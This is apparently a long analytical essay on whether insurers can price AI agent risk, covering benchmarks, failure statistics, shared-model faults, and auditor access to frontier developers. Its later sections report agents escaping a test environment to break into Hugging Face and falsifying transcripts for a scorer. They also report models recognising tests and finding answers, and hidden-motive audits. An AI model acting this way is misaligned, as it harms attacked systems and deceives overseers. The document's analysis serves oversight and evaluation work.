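Probability comes from performance evaluations, which count the system's failures on the ordinary work it will do for the customer. Severity comes from the cost of past incidents, including similar ones that didn't involve AI. Red-teaming adds an upper limit, for example by testing whether someone can trick the agent into paying out $10,000 or $10 million. Exposure is the amount of use, which the insurer would ideally take from the customer's usage records rather than estimate from its revenue. The remaining factors adjust for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses. The formula is a sketch and gives no values for these adjustments.

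It also skips a step, because a failure is not yet a claim. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to fill that gap. They point out that a pass or fail on a task doesn't tell an insurer what the agent could have damaged, whether anyone could claim for it, or how bad the worst case might be. Their method takes the log of everything an agent did on a job and scores each action, mainly by how hard it would be to undo. It then combines the score with the customer's assets and the policy terms:

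expected claim = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × (the part of the loss above the deductible, up to the limit)

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is how far the loss can be traced to the agent, and *ρ* is the share the customer bears. Suppose a job has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $60,000 loss, the deductible is $10,000, *v* is 0.8 and *ρ* is 0.1. The expected claim is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $36.

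On a simulated set of customers, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 per job to $569. But the researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses, so the result doesn't show that the prices would fit real claims. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs reached 68 percent. Both figures are for predicting whether a job fails, which should be easier than predicting whether it leads to a claim.

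### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current methods of evaluating AI models were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for it, according to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026). Gallagher Re mainly criticized benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that testers use to compare models.

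Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists five reasons from Gallagher Re why test results may not predict losses. A model that performs well on benchmarks can still invent facts or decide similar cases differently. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Narrow tests also push developers towards models that behave alike, which leaves insurers more exposed to a single kind of fault. No current method measures whether failures would hit many policyholders at once. Finally, fixed safeguards can't cover the effectively infinite variety of inputs people can give a deployed system.

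The last reason is weaker than the others. Drivers also meet an endless variety of situations, but insurers can still price motor cover because the dangerous ones recur often enough to sample. The claim that models are becoming alike is also doubtful. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from comparable models and got very different results, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards. The most serious gap is the lack of a measure of simultaneous failure, because improving the other tests would not fill it.

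Gallagher Re also complained that top models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. Testers have since switched to other tests. The current index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations and includes neither of those two, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

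A test score can also depend on how the tester counts refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a precaution, and customers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead. With that option on, the testing firm Vals AI measured a score of 93.18 percent in a later GPQA Diamond test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. A refusal might cause no loss for one company and make another miss a deadline, so neither score is right for every policyholder.

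The definition of failure matters just as much in safety tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1 percent of cases. The safety gap between the two models therefore depends on the definition, and an underwriter would have to choose the one that matches what the policy covers.

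Gallagher Re saw some progress in newer tests. It praised the research group Epoch AI for combining its own benchmarks with outside ones, which makes it harder to train models for the tests. It also praised Artificial Analysis for AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises invented answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched that test, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

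AutomationBench-AA, another part of the current index, comes closer to what an insurer needs. It tests an agent on 657 office tasks in simulated versions of software such as Gmail and Salesforce. An agent that finishes a task but breaks something it was supposed to leave alone scores zero for that task. But the test makes up only 5 percent of the index, so an overall score would hide the result.

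Gallagher Re put the cost of running Artificial Analysis' index on Claude Opus 4.6 at just under $5,000. That is about a quarter of the payment company's $20,000 premium, but the insurer could apply the result to every customer that uses the same model. It could not spread the cost of testing the payment company's own agent across other customers in this way.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Suppose a larger company's agent handles a million transactions a year and passes 3,000 test runs without a serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate could be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent, because an agent with that rate would pass all 3,000 runs about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the agent would have about 1,000 serious failures a year.

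The price depends on where in that range the actual number of failures falls. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reviewers catch 95 percent of failures, one uncaught failure in 50 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $500,000. With 1,000 failures a year, 50 get past the reviewers and one leads to a claim, so the expected loss is $500,000. With one failure a year, the expected loss is $500. The agent would probably pass the test in the second case and might pass it in the first, so the underwriter can't determine from the test which price to charge.

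To put an upper limit of ten on expected failures a year, the underwriter has to rule out any failure rate above one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 test runs without a failure. The expected loss would then be at most $5,000. A single failure during the test would raise the upper limit from ten failures a year to about 16.

Testing on that scale can cost more than the premium. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that its index cost $0.21 per task to run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $2.75 on Claude Fable 5. At those prices, 300,000 runs would cost between $63,000 and $825,000. Checking a payment should take less computing than most tasks in the index, so the actual cost might be much lower, but the insurer would have to pay it again after every important change to the agent.

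Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, instead of just recording whether it did. The researchers track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add queries, and project the trend from about 1,000 queries to 100,000. They acknowledge that the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of queries.

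*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead estimates the rate of a rare failure by extrapolating from conditions in which it is more common. In one experiment, the researchers used batches of 512 to 1,000 runs and compared the projection with a direct count of eight failures in 100,000. The further they extrapolated, the less certain the estimate became. Even the direct count is consistent with a true rate between about 3.5 and 16 in 100,000, so an insurer that relied on it might charge half or double the right price.

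### What breaks the calculation

The 0.1 percent figure depends on the 3,000 runs being independent. If the tester wrote 100 situations and ran each 30 times, and the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the situation, the underwriter effectively has about 100 independent observations. The upper limit is then 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a year.

Failures do cluster in this way. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks. The model failed five of the 63 runs, and three of those failures came from a single task that it never solved. If failures had been independent, the chance of at least one task failing all three times would have been about 1 percent.

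The steps within a run also depend on one another, because an agent that misreads an invoice carries the mistake into the steps that follow. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that when several layers of a system use the same model, one fault can disable them all. If the payment company replaced its human reviewers with a second copy of the agent's model, the reviewer would be more likely to misread the same invoices as the agent. If it missed half of the agent's errors instead of 5 percent, claims would be ten times as frequent, and separate tests of the agent and the reviewer might not reveal the higher miss rate.

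The customers may also use the system in ways the tester did not. Trout and colleagues mention an agent that starts by answering support questions and gradually gives more financial advice. They also warn that safeguards that hold on the first message often weaken by the tenth, which a test of single questions would miss. Repeating the same test would make the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to how customers use the system.

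Attackers cause a different kind of error, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one payment request in 100,000 happens to contain wording that makes the agent pay the wrong account. In ordinary use the company would see ten such requests a year, but a thief who discovers the wording can send it every day. Gallagher Re reports that the average time between disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. A red-team result could therefore be out of date the day after the test.

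Some defences don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Trout and colleagues highlight CaMeL, a design that keeps the agent's instructions separate from the material it reads, so that text in an invoice can't change the agent's task. They contrast it with filters that try to spot suspicious text, which an inventive enough attacker can get past. An underwriter could reasonably trust a design like CaMeL for longer than a low failure rate measured against last month's attacks.

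Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified a web-search test called BrowseComp while taking it, and had then found the answers. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* quotes Anthropic's engineers questioning whether fixed benchmarks "remain reliable when run in web-enabled environments".

A payment agent might notice that test invoices are invented and handle them more carefully than real ones, even though it has no answer key to find. If it recognised nine-tenths of the 3,000 test cases, only 300 would show the underwriter how it handles normal work, and the upper limit on the error rate would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Adding runs would not help much, because the agent would recognise most of those too. Testers can make recognition harder by replaying real payments from the company's records,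 and they can compare the test results with the error rate in live use. The BrowseComp case doesn't show how common such behaviour is in business agents, but an underwriter can't assume it doesn't happen.

### When 200 policyholders use one model

Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 claim in a year. The table compares two extremes. In the first, the companies' agents fail independently of one another. In the second, all 200 agents run on one model, and the only risk is a fault in that model that causes a claim at every company.

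| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year without claims | 13% | 99% |
| Cost of a one-in-100 year | about $3 million | $100 million |
| Typical variation in the average loss per policy, 200 policies | about $3,500 | about $50,000 |
| The same, with 20,000 policies | about $350 | about $50,000 |

An insurer can make its results more predictable by selling more policies if faults are independent, but selling more can't remove the uncertainty created by a shared fault. Xu and colleagues show this with a formula. If there is a probability *q* that a year brings a shared failure, then as the insurer sells more policies, the variance of the average loss per policy settles above zero, at *q*(1 − *q*) times the square of the difference between the average loss in a year with a shared failure and in a year without one.

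An underwriter who tested each of the 200 agents separately could get the same 1 percent in both columns. To tell the two cases apart, the insurer has to know which agents share a model and what else they have in common. Using the same test for all 200 agents is also a risk, because if the test misses a type of failure, the insurer will have undercharged all 200 companies.

The real market lies between the extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. But each company maintains several kinds of model that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second supplier in reserve. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread from agent to agent, but none had caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues wrote.

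Ordinary technology has already caused large shared losses. Rosanes cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses from an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. A hurricane damages one region, but a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many countries and industries at once. Gallagher Re warned of this in an earlier paper, which Bolivar describes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

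For now, insurers control the risk by setting low limits and excluding losses that start with the model's supplier. The exclusion is hard to apply because an agent's wrong answer might come from the model, the customer's instructions or a document the agent looked up. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims adjuster could send the same request to the model on its own to see whether it makes the same mistake. This requires detailed logs. If the model did cause the mistake, the deployer has no cover for a failure it could do little to prevent.

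### A policy year in 2026

Suppose an underwriter tested a deployer's agent in January 2026, and the deployer bought a twelve-month policy on 1 February. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Epoch AI. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked another new model, Claude Opus 5, first in its index, and Fable 5.1 was available by 2 September. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by early June and several versions of GPT-5.6 by mid-July. The model used in the January test would have been several generations old before the policy was eight months old.

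The original test remains more informative if the deployer keeps the old model instead of adopting each new one. The deployer can't always do this, because suppliers retire old models and sometimes alter current ones. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. A company using the updated model could have had a different risk for that week without changing anything itself.

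The US government can also force deployers to switch models. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it and the related Mythos 5 for all customers because of an export control order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Any deployer that had moved its agent to Fable 5 needed another model immediately. A backup supplier would have kept the business running, but the underwriter might never have tested the agent with that supplier's model.

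Usage also changes over the year. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If the company with a million transactions increased them by 300 percent, it would finish the year with four million transactions and four times as many failures, even if its agent stayed as reliable. An insurer can deal with this fairly easily by charging per transaction.

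Comparing scores from the start and end of the policy would not necessarily show what had changed, because the tests change too. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its index, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, scores rose slightly because the grading improved. Neither change in scores meant that any model had become more or less likely to cause a claim.

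Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks one run in 1,000 as a failure, an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs will appear to fail about 100 times as often as it does. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, partly because its tests rejected many valid solutions.

### Retesting, lapsing findings and monitoring

According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re wants testing to continue as models change and to include realistic inputs and deliberate attacks. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating the technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year, and giving customers time to fix what the auditors find. AIUC already tests quarterly. But Anthropic's first three releases in the example came 70 and 54 days apart, so a quarterly schedule could miss a model. Retesting whenever the model changes would be better,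 if the deployer knows about the change and tells the insurer.

A small retest would catch only large changes. Suppose the original agent causes ten serious failures in a million transactions, and a new version causes 100. The new version would still have about a three-in-four chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a serious failure. The insurer would have to pay for a much larger test or accept that it might miss a tenfold increase in risk.

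Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For an underwriter, this is clearly better than a certificate with a fixed expiry date, because it shows when the evidence no longer applies.

If cover ended when the test finding no longer applied, a deployer could lose its insurance because its supplier had updated a model. If cover continued at the old price, the insurer would carry a risk that nobody had measured. A policy could allow a few weeks for a retest and then adjust the premium, but both sides would have to agree on that in advance, and the insurer would still bear any losses in the meantime.

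Continuous monitoring avoids several weaknesses of testing. It uses the company's real transactions, so the data reflect its business and there is no test for the agent to recognise. The transactions also accumulate quickly. An agent that handles a million a year would handle about 150,000 to 190,000 in the 54 to 70 days between those Anthropic releases. If 150,000 transactions produced no failures, that would rule out a failure rate above one in 50,000, a much lower limit than 3,000 test runs can establish.

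But monitoring records only the failures somebody notices. An agent that pays a plausible fake invoice may leave nothing unusual in the log, and the company might not find out for months. The insurer also gets monitoring data only after it has begun to cover the losses. Monitoring therefore works best for frequent, moderate failures, because early ones can serve as a warning before claims mount up.

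Trout and colleagues expect cloud companies and model suppliers to provide much of the data eventually. A supplier could report the model version, how often its filters block requests, and how often the agent takes actions such as moving money. Detailed records of an agent's actions could show whether it stops for human approval when it should. Brundage and colleagues would combine such automatic checks with a new review after each major release or serious incident, and with slower, deeper audits of how the company is run. Of the schemes proposed so far, this combination best fits the pace of change in 2026, but it depends on suppliers and customers agreeing to share the data.

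### Claims matched to earlier scores

An insurer could test this directly by recording each policyholder's test results before cover began. At the end of the policy year, it would check whether the companies with better results had claimed less often or for smaller sums. It would need to compare companies within the same industry, because a bank's agent may score better than a shop's and still cause more expensive claims.

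Nobody appears to have published a comparison of test results with losses over a policy year. Xu and colleagues relied partly on simulated customers because closed claims for AI agents (claims that insurers have finished settling) "do not yet exist" as a body of data. In Insurance Thought Leadership, Proeve also knew of no public demonstration that test results predict losses. Trout and colleagues favour pricing from tests, but still treat the question as open. They expect frequent, labour-intensive auditing in the near term to show which tests predict losses best.

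Trout and colleagues find some encouragement in cyber insurance, where the best quarter of the largest US cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims over eight years than the market as a whole. Trout and colleagues credit better selection and supervision of customers. However, they defined the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest payouts, and some insurers would have had low payouts by luck even if all of them had been equally skilled. A fairer test would first identify the insurers with the strictest checks and then look at their claims.

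An AI insurer willing to check whether test results predict losses would still need years of claims data. Suppose half its customers scored well and have a 0.5 percent chance of a claim each year, while the other half scored badly and have a 1.5 percent chance. The insurer would need roughly 3,000 policy-years of data to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 200 customers, that would take 15 years, and none of the original models would still be in use by then. Several insurers could detect the difference sooner by pooling their records, and sooner still by also counting near misses.

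Munich Re has insured the measured performance of AI models since 2018, so it may already have some of the evidence for narrow systems. If it published the performance thresholds it warranted alongside the claims that followed, readers could see how well tests predict losses when someone can check each answer. No insurer could collect enough claims to make the same comparison for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

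## Whether outsiders can see enough of a frontier model

An insurer that covers a frontier developer against catastrophe will have no claims to learn from, so it has to rely on what it can see of the company and its models. Its view is limited because nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and because the developer decides which models, records and employees an outsider may examine. The insurer could learn a great deal from an inspection if the main obstacle is restricted access, but would learn little if it is the developer's own limited understanding of its models.

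### What developers can explain about their own models

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers use these numbers to try to work out how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain the whole mechanism by splitting a model into parts and describing how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

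One reason for Anthropic's change is that developers mostly check a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, and this may be getting less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer's monitoring could therefore weaken from one model to the next even if its staff were as careful as before. The UK AI Security Institute writes in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

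Researchers can now recover some of the information that a model processes but does not write in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of the model. One copy translates an activation into ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Researchers judge the translation by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The translations suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent in real conversations.

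An underwriter could use a figure like that straight away. If the payment agent passed 3,000 test runs and the method flagged 26 percent of them, the underwriter could discard those 780 runs and rely on the other 2,220, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.14 percent. The underwriter would not need a full explanation of the model, just as a life insurer doesn't need to know why one smoker has a heart attack and another doesn't.

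Hidden motives are much harder to find. Anthropic trained a small model to have a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and asked an auditor to find the motive. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the translations and less than 3 percent of the time without them. Even with the translations, an underwriter would learn very little from an audit that found nothing. Suppose the underwriter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a frontier model has a dangerous hidden motive. If the audit has a 15 percent chance of finding such a motive and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the underwriter's estimate only to 8.6 percent.

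The translations can also be wrong, and they cost too much to produce for every word of a long transcript. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (the small units that make up a network), even in very large models. One neuron in an older image model became famous because it responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that networks mix unrelated ideas. Cammarata thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. Others are doubtful, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob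 Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Even if Cammarata is right, an underwriter would still have to use what each neuron does to estimate how often the model causes a loss.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both obstacles. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

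*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. It also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

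However, the fact that would have mattered most to an insurer was that the system OpenAI now uses to monitor its agents' reasoning was not running, which had nothing to do with interpretability. OpenAI said that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An underwriter visiting in June could have asked whether anything was monitoring the agents during tests. That question is easy to think of in hindsight, but cyber insurers learned to ask a similar one about multi-factor authentication.

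### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead let more than 50 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, use the model to strengthen their own defences, as Weiss described in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine. The UK AI Security Institute also got early access, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, and could compare Mythos with the models it had tested since 2023.

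The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so. With only ten attempts, though, its true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent.

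The simulated network had nobody defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, which is what a cyber insurer would most want to know. The results were also soon out of date. By mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

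Gallagher Re did not think one government body's tests were enough. The broker also wanted developers to open restricted models to independent evaluators, according to Global Reinsurance. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," said Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security. An underwriter who can't narrow the range of possible losses charges more for uncertainty. In the payment example, that charge was $4,000 of a $20,000 premium. If it tripled while the company's expected loss stayed the same, the extra $8,000 would raise the premium by $10,000, to $30,000, because commissions, salaries and taxes take a fifth of whatever the customer pays. Pocock also told Rosanes that insurers might fall back on a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

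The argument is weaker for cyber insurers, who mostly need to know what attackers can do. Risk & Insurance reports that the institute found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests. Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a less clear advance in finding them. So outsiders could learn quite a lot about the model's abilities despite the restriction. These tests did not cover how well Anthropic protected the model from theft, which would matter more to an insurer of Anthropic.

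On 9 June, the day before Risk & Insurance published its account of Gallagher Re's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Insurers of deployers gained the most, because they could now test the product their customers would be using. But Fable 5 came with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so an outsider who asked it for attack code would be testing the safeguards and perhaps the weaker model. An insurer of the developer would also need to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy that had no safeguards, and this test would not show that.

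### Models that developers keep for themselves

Testing models on sale doesn't reveal much about the ones developers use internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had far more powerful models than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources were anonymous, and some thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

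If developers stop selling their best models, insurers of deployers will have less to worry about, because their customers will not be using those models. An insurer of a developer would still be exposed to them and couldn't test them by opening an account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests just before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

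Anthropic has pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

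NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes evaluators' access in OpenAI's safety pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

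Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, so an outsider can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI was right, its staff may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions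 unless they know exactly what they may share.

### Why policyholders withhold data

A developer may have good reasons to keep information from an insurer even when none of it is embarrassing. Its training methods are valuable to rivals. Brokers usually assemble a large policy from many insurers, each of which wants to see the application, so a secret could reach dozens of people. A list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards would also help an attacker, and insurers get hacked too, as CNA, a large American insurer, did in a 2021 ransomware attack.

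An insurer may later use a company's disclosures against it. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems, and the two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. The more questions a developer answers about its safeguards, the more statements its insurer can check after a loss.

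Developers may also worry that plaintiffs could obtain what they tell insurers. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One, which was being sued over a data breach, to give the plaintiffs a report by the security firm Mandiant. The bank had argued that the report was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it for the litigation. A risk assessment that a developer prepares for an insurance application would probably have a weaker claim to protection, since its purpose is commercial. If the assessment mentioned a danger that later harmed someone, the plaintiff could use it to show that the developer had known about the danger. A confidentiality agreement with the insurer would not stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over the assessment.

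### What the law lets an insurer see

California's S.B. 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. An underwriter can compare these documents with the developer's answers on an insurance application. But companies may redact trade secrets and security details, and a summary is unlikely to contain the failure rates needed for a causal risk model.

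The more useful documents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must send it reports of serious safety incidents and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts both from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents, which might help an insurer estimate how common they are across the industry but wouldn't show which developer is the most careful. An insurer could also ask an applicant for copies of what it sent to the state. The documents already exist, and the law forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so they should be more reliable than answers written for an insurer.

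The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test for severe risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. This access would fill the gap that Fable 5's safeguards leave.

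The full results go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. An evaluator working for an insurer could perhaps apply for access, although the code's purpose is to reduce severe risks, not to help insurers set prices. The code also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it would be less useful to an insurer worried about internal models.

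### What an insurer can ask for

An insurer can refuse to sell a policy until the applicant answers its questions. In England, the Insurance Act 2015 also requires a business to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a prudent insurer to ask more. American insurers generally have to ask the right questions. In both countries, the insurer's bargaining power depends on how much the applicant needs the policy. A start-up that can't win customers without insurance will probably answer, but OpenAI, whose reported cover is small compared with the claims it might face, can more easily walk away.

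An insurer can also make cover depend on an answer it cannot check. If OpenAI said it monitored every internal agent, the policy could require it to keep doing so. OpenAI would then have a reason to check, and the insurer might not have to pay if the monitoring was off, though that could again leave the victims of a catastrophe without compensation.

On-site review is the most promising way to learn about controls inside a frontier developer. The reviewer could examine records without taking copies and send the insurer short answers to agreed questions, such as whether monitoring covers all internal agents and who can switch it off. This would protect trade secrets fairly well, though a court could still demand the answers. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly describe the limits on its work at OpenAI. Without such disclosure, an underwriter could not tell whether a reviewer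 had found no problem or had not been free to look for one.

An experiment could show whether secrecy or ignorance is the greater obstacle. Two teams of underwriters would each estimate a range for the same developer's losses, one from public documents and the other after an on-site review at the highest AI Assurance Level then available. If the second team could justify a much narrower range, secrecy would be the main problem, and insurers should press for access. If both ranges were equally wide, more access would not help much until the science improved. Apollo's work at OpenAI may provide some evidence sooner. If Apollo can't tell whether the models undermine their controls, its account of what limited the work should help show whether OpenAI withheld something Apollo needed or nobody yet knows how to find out.

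## Whether insurers can hire or train the people

Apollo Research could send six people to OpenAI because it already employed them. An insurer that wanted its own reviewers would have to hire from a very small field or train its existing staff. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR in 2022, says the field lacks people more than money. She told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the staff, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

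### The skills an insurer needs

Suppose a frontier developer wants cover in case its agents escape from a test and damage another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Somebody has to design an evaluation that shows whether the agents would try to escape. A security engineer has to judge whether the test environment would hold them. Someone who knows how developers run their safety work has to check that the monitoring is on and that staff act on its alerts. An actuary then uses these findings to estimate how often such incidents would happen and the range of their costs, and a lawyer works out whether the damaged company could sue, and for how much.

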